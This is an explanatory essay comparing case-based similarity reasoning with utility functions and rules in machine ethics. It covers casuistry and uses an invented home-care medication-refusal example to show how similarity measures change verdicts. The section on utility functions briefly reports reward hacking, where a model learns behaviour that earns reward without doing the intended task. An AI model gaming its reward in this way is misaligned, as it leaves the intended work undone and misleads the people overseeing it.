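# Case-based similarity reasoning as an alternative to utility functions in machine ethics

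## The problem: telling a machine what is right by cases, rules or utilities

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers work on building machines that can act in morally acceptable ways on their own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 machines that researchers had either built or described in enough detail for someone else to build. The designer of such a machine has to decide where its moral verdicts will come from. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, sort the field by that choice into approaches based on rules, consequences, virtues, and datasets or examples.

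In case-based similarity reasoning, the designer gives the machine a set of situations that people have already judged, and the machine decides a new situation by finding the stored ones most similar to it. The usual alternatives are to write rules for the machine to obey or a numerical score for it to maximise. These approaches differ most obviously in what the designer has to write down in advance.

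### Utility functions

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an act can usually turn out in more than one way, the theory ranks acts by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes each one:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The right act is the one with the highest expected utility.

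The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a long walk with a 0.6 chance of rain. Taking an umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, with a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes would keep the same order. But taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4, and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

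This makes the designer's task harder, because ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough. The designer must also decide how far apart the outcomes are, and supply the probabilities or a way to estimate them. Only the relative spacing matters, so doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, changes no advice. Philosophers disagree about what utilities measure, though the arithmetic is the same on each view. Bentham and Mill took them to measure pleasure or happiness, most decision theorists now take them to measure preference, and John Broome takes them to measure how good outcomes objectively are.

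Expected utility is central to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human requests and values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticises the prevailing approach, lists expected utility theory among that approach's basic commitments, as its standard of rational agency. The main worry is that a machine will maximise its utility score at the expense of what the designer meant the score to represent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives the example of a model being trained to finish a boat race quickly. If the reward is a poor proxy for that task, the model can learn some other behaviour that earns a lot of reward without making it better at racing. Researchers call this reward hacking. Designers can also have trouble choosing the utility function in the first place. Eckersley, writing from the Partnership on AI, argued that some goals are independent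 of each other and hard to reduce to a single scale. Whether a utility function could in principle represent every moral view is a separate dispute.

### Rules

A rule-based specification states the conditions under which an action is required, permitted or forbidden. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a specification written as a short C program. Each candidate action has six yes-or-no entries recording whether it involves a deliberate lie, disclosure of private information, serious harm, danger to human life, a violation of autonomy, or discrimination. A separate table lists the ethical properties, each with a name, a priority, a mark showing whether it is a hard limit, and a test for violations. The program compares actions by the violations it finds.

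The part of the program that makes the comparison contains no account of what truth or autonomy is. This makes it easy to inspect and the table easy to change, but someone must already have decided whether each action violates autonomy, which may be most of the moral question in a case like a patient's refusal of treatment.

Other systems allow exceptions to their rules. The architecture in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) has default rules, which hold unless something defeats them, and a priority order for when the agent cannot meet two obligations at once. With either kind of rule, the designer writes down conditions, what follows from them, and which rule takes priority in a conflict, but does not have to assign numbers to outcomes.

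One worry about rules is that nobody can word them well enough in advance. Caputo takes the standard illustration from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the rule "no vehicles in the park", the word "vehicles" plainly covers a lorry but may or may not cover a child's tricycle, and a longer definition only replaces such borderline cases with others. Aristotle made a different objection in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that laws are universal but that no universal statement is correct about some things, so even a perfectly clear rule will sometimes give the wrong result. In those cases, he wanted the judge to decide as the legislator would have done if present. He compared this to the lead measuring strip used by the builders of Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone.

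### Cases and the maxim "treat like cases alike"

A designer can also supply judgements on particular situations instead of a general statement. A case is a described situation together with the verdict people reached on it and, in some models, their reason. A settled case is one whose verdict people accept and use to judge other cases, and the case base is the stored collection of settled cases. A new case is a situation that has no verdict yet.

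The designer need not explain why the stored verdicts are right or put a utility on any outcome, but must still supply a vocabulary for describing situations, the verdicts themselves, and some way of telling how alike two situations are. Critics focus on the last of these. Caputo retells another of Hart's examples, in which a father tries to teach his son to take off his hat in church by taking off his own. The boy cannot tell from the act alone whether to copy the bare head, the hand his father used or the moment he chose, so somebody has to choose which features count. Caputo states the general worry in the words of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that any case is like, and unlike, any other in an infinite number of ways.

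Caputo also thinks rules and cases are harder to separate than this implies. People learn what a rule means from examples of its application, and an example helps them little until they know which of its facts mattered. That seems right, and it suggests that a case-based design mostly postpones the work of generalising rather than avoiding it.

The usual reason for giving resemblance moral weight is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces to Plato's *Laws* and to Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle was writing about the distribution of goods. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he said that quarrels arise when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones, and he defined a just distribution as one in which shares are proportional to merit. If Ann has done twice as much work as Ben,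 and work is the merit that counts, Ann should get twice as much.

The difficulty is the condition about merit. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit in some sense, but supporters of democracy mean free status by it, supporters of oligarchy mean wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy mean excellence. A person who thinks slaves naturally inferior to citizens can therefore follow the maxim to the letter while treating them worse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the maxim lends little support to a critique of social inequalities. For a machine, the maxim amounts to a demand for consistency, meaning that two situations with different verdicts must differ in some way that accounts for the verdicts. This consistency is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that the verdicts are good, since a case base full of bad verdicts can also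 be consistent.

### The case-based cycle

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the method its standard form, a cycle of four steps that starts from a description of a new problem: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. They had medicine, engineering and finance in mind more than ethics. The first program they count as case-based, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. The cycle also applies to moral questions, but with one serious complication. Suppose the machine is a home-care assistant, and the patient has just refused a medicine.

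The assistant first describes the situation in the vocabulary of the case base, dropping irrelevant details and inferring or asking for missing ones. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who is reminded of an earlier patient, and add that the symptoms should prompt the memory, not the colour of the patient's hair.

In the retrieval step that follows, the assistant searches the case base for refusals like this one. It typically uses a rough match to gather plausible candidates, then compares them more closely to pick the best.

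It then reuses what it has found. In the simplest systems, which only sort things into classes, the new case takes the class of the most similar stored case without adjustment. Other systems adapt the old solution to the new circumstances. If the closest settled case ended with a call to the clinician the same evening, and tonight's medicine can safely wait, the assistant might move the call to the morning.

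The proposed verdict now needs review, which Aamodt and Plaza call revision. The solution is applied in the real world or evaluated by a teacher, and repaired if it fails. Moral verdicts are harder to test this way than engineering ones. A drilling engineer who relies on an old case soon finds out whether the well blows out. If an assistant respects a patient's refusal and the patient falls ill, that does not show that respecting the refusal was wrong, nor would a good outcome show that it was right. So a person or a group of people more or less has to review moral verdicts, and the system will be no better than their judgement.

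Last, the assistant stores the result, either by adding a new settled case or by amending an old one, so it handles the next refusal with a slightly different case base. After a failure, it should also record the reason so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Aamodt and Plaza regard this storing as a form of learning, and they think it is practical because keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalising from it.

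### The medication example

A small example lets us compare the methods on the same data. The example, including its numbers and verdicts, is invented and has no clinical authority.

When a patient refuses a medicine, the home-care assistant must either respect the refusal or notify a clinician. Two scores from 0 to 10 describe each situation: the harm the assistant expects if the patient goes without the medicine, and how well the patient understands what refusing means. There are four settled cases, A to D, and one new case, X.

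| Case | Harm | Understanding | Settled verdict | Notify if harm is 5 or more | Harm minus understanding, notify if positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | notify | notify | 6: notify |
| B | 2 | 8 | respect | respect | −6: respect |
| C | 4 | 9 | respect | respect | −5: respect |
| D | 9 | 6 | notify | notify | 3: notify |
| X | 6 | 7 | none yet | notify | −1: respect |

Case A might involve a confused patient who refuses a heart drug, and case B a lucid patient who is tired of taking a mild painkiller. In case D, the settled verdict is to notify even though the patient understands the situation fairly well, because the expected harm is so great.

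The last two columns are baselines, one for rules and one for utilities. A designer who prefers rules looks at the four verdicts and writes "notify if harm is 5 or more". A designer who prefers utilities treats the harm score as the value of what notifying would save, and the understanding score as the value lost by overriding someone who understands their own decision. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the expected utility of notifying minus that of respecting the refusal, and the assistant notifies if the result is positive.

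Both designers match all four settled cases but disagree on X. The assistant notifies under the rule, because the harm of 6 is over the threshold, but respects the refusal under the score, because 6 − 7 = −1.

Both designers fit the four verdicts correctly, but other thresholds and weights would fit them too. Any harm threshold above 4 and no higher than 8 reproduces all four, but X comes out as "notify" if the threshold is 6 or less and as "respect" if it is higher. The score can also vary if the designer multiplies understanding by a weight *w* before subtracting it. Every weight from 4/9 (about 0.44) up to, but not including, 1.5 gives the right answer on A, B, C and D, but X comes out as "notify" if the weight is below 6/7 (about 0.86) and as "respect" otherwise. The disagreement over X therefore comes from the designers' choice of a threshold of 5 and a weight of 1, which the settled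 cases did not require.

A case-based designer starts from the same four verdicts. Case X has more expected harm than C and less than D, and its patient understands more than D's and less than C's. On both measures, X falls between a case decided "respect" and one decided "notify", so the answer from a method that follows the closest settled case depends on how the method measures closeness.

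## Casuistry: reasoning from paradigm cases

Casuistry, from the Latin *casus* ("case"), settles moral questions by comparing them with clear cases. Christian theologians used this method centuries before anyone tried it on a computer. It developed largely around confession, where a priest had to decide how serious a particular killing, lie or loan was. Casuists have no formula for how close a new case is to a clear one, and rely on judgement instead.

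Modern interest in the method comes mostly from *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), in which the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that casuistry owed its bad name to misuse and that medical ethics could use it again. Jonsen's encyclopedia entry *Casuistry* (1995) repeats the book's definition, in which casuists analyse moral problems through paradigms and analogies to reach expert opinions about particular obligations. They state these opinions as rules and maxims that hold with certainty only in typical conditions. A paradigm case is one so clear that nearly everyone agrees on its verdict. A maxim is a short moral generalisation that people cite in arguments, such as "do no harm".

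### How a casuist works through a case

In *Methods in Bioethics*, John Arras (2017) illustrates casuistry with the case of a boy born at 28 weeks. After ten months in hospital he weighed 6.6 pounds. He had suffered strokes and seizures and could not absorb enough food. The doctors and nurses thought they were torturing him for no good reason, but his parents wanted everything done.

The casuist first establishes the circumstances: the boy's condition and prognosis, what each person wants, and how they all reached this impasse. For clinical cases, Jonsen and two colleagues proposed four standard headings, which they called topics: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life, and context, such as the cost of care.

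Next the casuist looks for the maxims that apply. Parents should normally make medical decisions for their children, but doctors need not offer futile treatment. These maxims conflict here, so listing them doesn't decide the case.

The casuist then places the case in a taxonomy, a series of similar cases running from a paradigm of acceptable conduct to a paradigm of unacceptable conduct. At one end are well-informed, well-meaning parents, whose right to decide hardly anyone disputes. At the other end is a case the hospital unit had handled several years before. A child with a fatal chromosomal condition had been born with its gut outside its body, and the parents insisted on surgery as God's will. The whole team agreed to refuse because the operation would have caused a lot of pain and done no good.

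Finally, the casuist judges how much the circumstances differ from those of each paradigm and whether the differences matter. The team saw obvious differences between the two children but gave more weight to what the cases shared, which was futile treatment and a heavy burden on the child.

In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) calls the internal structure of a case its morphology. He uses "kinetics" for the way unusual circumstances can turn a marginal case into a paradigm for later ones, roughly as happened with the earlier child in Arras's example.

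Casuists do not fix the weight of a maxim in advance. The designer of a utility function for the medication example must choose a weight for understanding before case X comes up, then apply it to every case. A casuist thinks respect for the patient's choice may prevail in one refusal and give way in another, depending on the details. Judging those details takes what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Casuists therefore claim near-certainty only for the paradigms and some degree of probability for everything else.

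In the medication example, A and B are the natural paradigms. Compared with B, X has three times the expected harm (6 rather than 2), but the patient's understanding is almost the same (7 rather than 8). Compared with A, X has slightly less expected harm, and the patient understands the refusal well rather than barely. The intermediate cases also point in different directions. X's harm of 6 is closer to C's 4 than to D's 9, which favours respecting the refusal, but its understanding of 7 is closer to D's 6 than to C's 9, which favours notifying. Casuistry therefore gives no single verdict on X from the two scores alone, and a casuist would want to know more before deciding, for instance whether the harm is reversible.

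### A series of killings, from clear to doubtful

In 1556, the Spanish canon lawyer Martín de Azpilcueta published a handbook for confessors that grouped sins under the Ten Commandments and moved from obvious cases to complicated ones. The commandment against killing shows how such a series works.

Casuistic reasoning about killing can begin with a vicious, unprovoked attack on an innocent person, where the prohibition plainly applies. In the next case, the victim kills the attacker to save their own life. This is still a killing, but nearly everyone accepts it as an exception. If the attacker is a thief who wants only money, the defender's life is no longer at stake. The reason for the exception is therefore weaker, and whether killing him is justified may depend on how much he is taking and whether shouting would stop him. The case is more doubtful still when the attacker slaps a gentleman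 and threatens only his honour.

Some casuists excused even killing in defence of honour, arguing that a gentleman's honour was worth as much to him as his life. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned this opinion and the opinion that a person may ordinarily kill a thief to save one gold coin.

Each step in the series is fairly small, but the last case has almost none of the features that justified self-defence in the paradigm. A casuist can avoid this drift by comparing every new case with the paradigm as well as with its nearest neighbour. The danger is greater for a machine that stores its own verdicts as settled cases, because each doubtful step then becomes a starting point for the next.

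### The commission that agreed on cases

Jonsen and Toulmin came to casuistry through their work with a US national commission that drew up ethical guidance for research on human subjects from 1974 to 1978. Jonsen was one of its eleven commissioners and Toulmin worked with its staff. By their account, the members began with clear examples of harm or unfairness, moved on to harder ones, and usually agreed even on detailed recommendations. But Toulmin remarked that "they could not agree why they agreed about it", as quoted in *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995). When they gave their reasons, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

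This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. It comes from two participants who went on to promote casuistry, and nobody knows how the same eleven people would have done if they had started from principles. The commission's work also involved principles. Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, points out that Congress had told the commission to explore basic ethical principles and that it struggled with them throughout those four years. Beauchamp has his own stake, as co-author of the best-known principle-based textbook in medical ethics.

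Agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts were right. In a 1990 review of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, James Gaffney complained that Jonsen and Toulmin seemed sure the commission's conclusions were correct but gave readers no reason to share their confidence. Benjamin lists several bad reasons a committee can agree, including a forceful chair, a narrow membership and groupthink. Committees also sometimes fail to agree on cases. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse lifesaving blood transfusions, and then gave up on a policy.

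Still, the story makes it plausible that a group can compile a case base without first agreeing on a moral theory, which would be convenient for a designer. But commissioners who agreed on the existing cases for different reasons may disagree about the next one, as the two designers did over X.

### How casuistry fell into disrepute

Casuistry was at its height between about 1550 and 1650. In the century after 1565, authors published more than six hundred books of cases, many in several editions. Jesuits, whose order specialised in confession and moral education, became the best-known casuists.

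They also became the best-known defenders of probabilism, a doctrine about what a person may do when good authorities disagree, which the Dominican Bartolomé de Medina had first put forward. A "probable" opinion was one with sound arguments and respected authors behind it, and two opposed opinions could both be probable. M. W. F. Stone, in another encyclopedia entry on casuistry, explains that a probabilist allowed people to act on the less probable of the two. If most theologians thought a certain contract was usury but a few respected ones thought it was not, a merchant could sign it with a clear conscience.

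Critics thought this led to laxism, the habit of excusing nearly anything on slender grounds. The most damaging critic was the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who had sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that the Jesuits opposed. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), he quoted the casuists' own solutions to discredit them. For example, the Church forbade duels, but one casuist saw no harm in a challenged man strolling to the field where his opponent was waiting and defending himself if attacked.

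Jonsen replies that Pascal took cases out of context and chose only those that suited him, so Pascal discredited lax casuistry and not the method. That may be fair to the better casuists, but Beauchamp's explanation of the decline is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. He says it had become clear that rival casuists could easily use the same forms of argument to justify opposite conclusions. He expects the modern revival to fail in the same way unless stable principles support it.

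A machine could repeat the mistake without anyone intending it. In the medication example, C supports a reasonable argument for respecting the refusal in X, and D supports one for notifying. A probabilist assistant could do either, so whoever controls it could choose whichever answer was more convenient. Adding settled cases could make this worse, since a larger case base is more likely to contain support for both sides. The Dominicans who opposed probabilism insisted on following the better-supported opinion, but to do that a machine needs a way to rank the support.

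### Modern objections and replies

Some critics doubt that casuistry can work in a society without shared values. Arras gives the example of American health care. The political theorist Michael Walzer concluded from existing public programmes that Americans were already committed to care according to need. Someone else could see the same programmes as reluctant exceptions to a free market, and casuistry alone provides no way to decide which interpretation is correct.

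Arras partly defends casuistry against this objection. He points out that philosophers don't agree about abstract justice either, so moving to theory would not produce the missing consensus. He adds that comparing cases can narrow a disagreement without ending it. Members of a New York State task force, he reports, had competing theories of what was wrong with surrogate motherhood contracts, but could all conclude that the contracts were a form of baby-selling. He doesn't expect this to work for abortion. I think that is about right, but it means casuistry is least useful where people most want help, so a designer would still need another way to decide those cases.

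Casuistry also has difficulty when a new case belongs to two series with different verdicts. Arras describes a proposal to take organs for transplant from anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain. Supporters compared these infants to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared them to fetuses that cannot survive, and the national commission had ruled out research that would shorten those fetuses' lives. Arras and Beauchamp conclude that choosing between such comparisons requires principles of relevance that the cases themselves don't supply.

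Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, proposes a way to test the comparisons. He builds on a model by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, who illustrate it with Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter whom a family sheltered during the Nazi occupation. The mother decided they had to give him up, because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were the one in hiding. She could find no relevant difference between the two young men and changed her mind.

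In this model, people notice that they have judged two apparently similar cases differently, and feel the inconsistency. They then either revise the judgment they are less sure of or propose a difference between the cases that would justify both judgments. They test any proposed difference on further cases. For instance, someone who thinks a bystander need not save a drowning child when other people are present can test that difference by imagining that the others do nothing.

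Paulo's addition, Consistency Reasoning Casuistry, borrows the structure of a common-law judgment. The casuist describes the case, states the moral question, reasons about it, and records the answer as a tentative rule that can guide later cases. This makes it much easier to see where two casuists disagree. But consistency alone doesn't determine which verdict to give up. The mother could have stayed consistent by reaching the horrible conclusion that the other family should surrender Marius too. Paulo also accepts that a casuist needs some prior idea of what is morally relevant.

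Another common complaint is that casuistry is conservative. If paradigms come from existing convictions, and those convictions are prejudiced, even careful reasoning from them will extend the prejudice to new cases. Beauchamp says that casuists have no clear way to prevent biased development of cases.

The comparison with common law provides a partial answer, because judges can depart from earlier decisions. Paulo emphasises distinguishing, in which the casuist narrows an old rule by adding a condition, provided that the narrower rule still gives the old verdict in the old case. Suppose case C has given the assistant the rule "respect a refusal if understanding is 7 or more", which also covers X. The casuist may add "and harm is 5 or less". The narrower rule still gives the right verdict on B and C but no longer covers X. The procedure allows this change but does not require it, so a casuist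 can follow the procedure and still revise a rule badly.

Courts can also reject a precedent. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against homosexual acts in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing from earlier cases on contraception, abortion and privacy at home, and the Court adopted his conclusion when it overruled *Bowers* in 2003. Arras uses the dissent to show that reasoning from precedent can be progressive, but adds that Blackmun also relied on a strong principle of individual liberty. So the example supports casuists who give principles some independent force more than it supports those who don't. The analogy with common law is also limited because casuists have no judges with the authority to make a ruling binding.

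Arras also thinks casuists pay too little attention to consequences. In a case on physician-assisted suicide, a US appeals court extended earlier rulings on abortion and on ending life support, and declined to consider whether a general policy might lead to abuse. Someone should assess the combined effect of the home-care assistant's verdicts, because an assistant installed in ten thousand homes will apply the same verdict to every similar case, while a doctor decides one case at a time.

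### Particularism and reflective equilibrium

Casuistry has two close relatives in moral philosophy. One is moral particularism, whose best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, holds that moral thought doesn't depend on principles and that a feature can favour an act in one case but be irrelevant or even count against it in another. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library.

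Toulmin's early writing comes close to this. Arras calls such casuists "hard-core" because they treat principles as only summaries of verdicts on cases, and he contrasts them with moderates, who think a principle can correct a verdict. But even a hard-core casuist expects what mattered in a paradigm to matter in similar cases, because otherwise the paradigm couldn't guide judgment. If Dancy is right, that expectation is never safe, and a machine that treats each feature as always counting for an action or always counting against it will sometimes go wrong. Paulo tries to allow for this by treating the rules he draws from paradigms as defeasible, meaning that further circumstances can defeat them.

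In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, people compare their verdicts on cases with their general principles and adjust either until they all fit together. Even a confident verdict may be revised. Casuists protect paradigm cases more, and if an attractive principle conflicts with one, they usually drop the principle. Arras suggests making casuistry one part of reflective equilibrium, and Beauchamp likewise sees no real conflict between cases and principles.

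### What a machine would need at each step

A machine needs some way to gather the relevant circumstances of a case. Jonsen's four topics could serve as headings in a case record, but somebody has to fill them in. Arras warns that clinical case reports often give the doctor's view and leave out those of nurses and social workers. An assistant that records only harm and understanding will miss the patient's reason for refusing, which is that the tablets make her sick.

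To find the maxims, a machine needs a list of them, the conditions under which each applies, and a record of which one prevailed in each settled case. The medication example doesn't record which maxim prevailed. The verdict in D might mean that very serious harm outweighs a fairly well-informed refusal, or that a patient who scores below 7 for understanding should not decide alone. Both readings fit all four settled cases. Under the second reading, the patient in X may decide for herself, but the first leaves open whether a harm of 6 is serious enough to override her.

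To build the series, the machine needs a measure of similarity and labels that distinguish paradigms from merely settled cases. It also needs a way to detect when a case belongs to two series at once, as the case of the anencephalic infants did.

The final judgement is the hardest step to program, because casuists never wrote down how they made it. Jonsen admits that even seventeenth-century casuists had no overall method for resolving moral problems. A programmer can substitute a formula, but the formula fixes in advance weights that casuists deliberately leave open. Training a model to imitate experienced people avoids writing the formula, though the model may also learn their prejudices. A more cautious design would have the machine estimate how far each new case is from the paradigms, act alone when the case is close to A or B, and pass a case like X to a person.

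## Describing a situation and measuring likeness

Whether the home-care assistant respects the refusal in case X depends on whether X is more like C or more like D. A casuist would use judgement, but a program has to calculate an answer. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that common law requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but doesn't specify how to determine similarity. They add that similarity can depend on a person's viewpoint and on the outcome that person wants.

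To calculate likeness, someone has to choose which features of a situation to record, how much weight to give each one, and which formula combines them into a single figure. In the medication example, changing any one of these choices can change the verdict on X.

### Weighted distance

The simplest measure places each case on a graph, with harm on one axis and understanding on the other. The squared distance between X and a settled case S is

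$$d^2(X,S) = w_h\,(h_X-h_S)^2 + w_u\,(u_X-u_S)^2$$

where $h$ and $u$ are the scores for harm and understanding, and $w_h$ and $w_u$ are their weights. If both weights are 1, the squared distance from X is 8 to C (2² + 2²), 10 to D (3² + 1²), 17 to B and 29 to A. C is the nearest, so the assistant respects the refusal.

Suppose the designer keeps the weight on harm at 1 and raises the weight on understanding to *w*. The squared distance becomes 4 + 4*w* to C and 9 + *w* to D, so D is nearer once *w* exceeds 5/3. At a weight of 2, for example, the squared distances are 12 to C and 11 to D, so the assistant notifies the clinician.

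A designer can make this change without realising it. If the assistant scored understanding from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, every difference in understanding would double and its square would quadruple. That has the same effect as a weight of 4, so the choice of scale alone would change the verdict to "notify".

The distance formula matters too. City-block distance adds up the plain differences instead of their squares. By this measure, C and D tie, at 2 + 2 and 3 + 1. Psychologists use both kinds of distance, and it isn't always obvious which one fits. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) cite an experiment in which the instructions people received could affect which one fit better.

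### Why valuing understanding more can override the patient

A designer who thinks the assistant should defer more to patients who understand their situation would naturally raise the weight on understanding. But the patient in X understands her refusal fairly well, and raising the weight makes the assistant decide against respecting her refusal. The utility score from the medication example changes as the designer intended. With a weight of 2 on understanding, it is 6 − 14 = −8, which favors "respect" more clearly than before.

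This happens because the utility score multiplies the weight by the amount of understanding, which always counts towards respecting the refusal, while the distance formula multiplies it by the gap between two patients' understanding. X's score of 7 is closer to D's 6 than to C's 9, so a heavier weight favours D, whatever the verdict in D was.

Distance also doesn't reflect the direction of a difference. Compared with D, X involves less harm and a patient who understands more, and both differences weaken the case for notifying. But X would be the same distance from D if its patient had scored 5 for understanding instead of 7. A similarity weight therefore represents how closely two cases should match on a feature before one guides the other, not how strong a reason the feature provides. A designer who confuses the two can get the opposite of what they intended.

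### Tversky's contrast model

Treating similarity as distance brings in two assumptions that don't fit human judgements very well. Distance is symmetric, so X is as far from D as D is from X. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so two things that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. Tversky (1977) questioned both assumptions in *Features of Similarity*. Against the triangle inequality, he pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

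In Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, each object is a set of features. The similarity of *a* to *b* is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the features that both objects have, $A-B$ those that only *a* has, and $B-A$ those that only *b* has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. People who judge how similar *a* is to *b* tend to focus on *a*, so Tversky expected $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$. If so, a less prominent object should seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round.

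Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries switched between the groups. On average, they gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first. Tversky still called symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

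To apply the model to the medication example, we need to turn scores into features. Tversky suggests treating a louder tone as having all the features of a softer one and some more. In the same way, a harm score of 6 becomes six units of harm. X shares 11 units with C (4 of harm and 7 of understanding) and 12 with D (6 of each), and each comparison leaves four units unmatched. With all three weights at 1, X's similarity is 7 to C and 8 to D, so the assistant notifies.

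But suppose the designer had recorded safety, defined as 10 minus harm. X still shares 11 units with C but now only 7 with D, again with four unmatched in each comparison. The similarities become 7 and 3, and the assistant respects the refusal. The two descriptions contain the same information, and the distance formula gives the same result for both. Someone could deliberately redescribe a case to change the verdict, but an honest designer could also change it by accident.

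The direction of comparison can also change which case ranks first. Suppose the program uses the earlier harm scores, with $\theta$ at 0.25, $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5. If it calculates how similar X is to each settled case, D ranks first, with 0.5 against −0.25 for C. If it calculates how similar each settled case is to X, C ranks first, with −0.25 against −0.5 for D.

Tversky compares his theory with expected utility theory, since both derive a numerical scale from assumptions about how people order things. But he notes that utility theorists propose their axioms as principles of rational behaviour, while his are only meant to describe how people judge. So even if the contrast model predicted every human judgement of similarity, that wouldn't be a reason to think an assistant should decide cases by it.

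### Structure mapping

Lists of scores and features leave out how the facts of a case are connected. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that a good analogy depends on these connections. Her theory separates attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which link two or more. In the analogy between an atom and the solar system, "the sun is yellow" states an attribute, and "the planet revolves around the sun" states a relation.

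A person who understands the analogy first matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet. They then discard the objects' attributes and try to carry over the relations between them, giving priority to relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because it belongs to the same system as attraction and orbit.

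Structure mapping needs a fuller description than the two scores in the medication example, which contain no relations. Suppose the patient in X refuses her tablets because they make her sick. In one settled case, a man refused the same tablets because he wrongly believed the pharmacist was poisoning him. In another, a woman gave up physiotherapy because it left her in pain for days. Structure mapping picks the physiotherapy case because it has the same causal structure as X, in which a treatment causes suffering and the suffering leads to the refusal. This choice seems right, even though the shared tablets make the other case look closer.

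Programmers have used this approach for legal and moral cases. MoralDM, for example, is a program that compares moral dilemmas. Rissland and colleagues describe GREBE, a legal program that matches cases by their structure and also reasons with rules. In a blind test, an expert graded analyses by GREBE and by law students, and GREBE's compared favourably with the students'.

The method has a weakness when applied to moral cases, because Gentner's mapping rules depend on the form of a description, not its content. If a case record contains a long causal chain about late pharmacy deliveries and one isolated fact about a patient's fear, the preference for connected systems gives the deliveries more weight than the fear. Somebody still has to decide what to record and which connections matter morally.

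A program also has to find the right case before mapping it, and people are not very good at finding one. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports a study in which researchers asked participants for a persuasive analogy to a scenario. Each scenario was analogous to one in a popular film that the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. Experts do better in their own field. An assistant that searched its case base the way most people search their memories would probably retrieve the case of the man with the tablets rather than that of the woman with the physiotherapy.

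### The cosine of text embeddings

Nowadays a designer can avoid scoring cases by hand and compare written descriptions instead. A language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

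$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

The medication scores show how the formula behaves, although they are not embeddings. The cosine is about 0.958 between X and C and 0.963 between X and D, so D is slightly closer and the assistant notifies. A cosine depends only on the proportions between scores. A patient with a harm score of 3 and an understanding score of 3.5 would therefore match X perfectly, despite facing half the harm.

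With real embeddings, the features and weights come from training, so nobody chooses them one by one. This saves a lot of work and lets the assistant use details that a two-number record would miss, but it also makes the basis of a comparison hard to inspect. A model trained to capture general relatedness of meaning will not necessarily capture moral relevance. For example, two reports that differ only in whether the patient "understands" or "does not understand" the refusal have the same topic and nearly all the same words, so their embeddings may be very close even though that difference should often change the verdict.

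### Goodman: everything resembles everything

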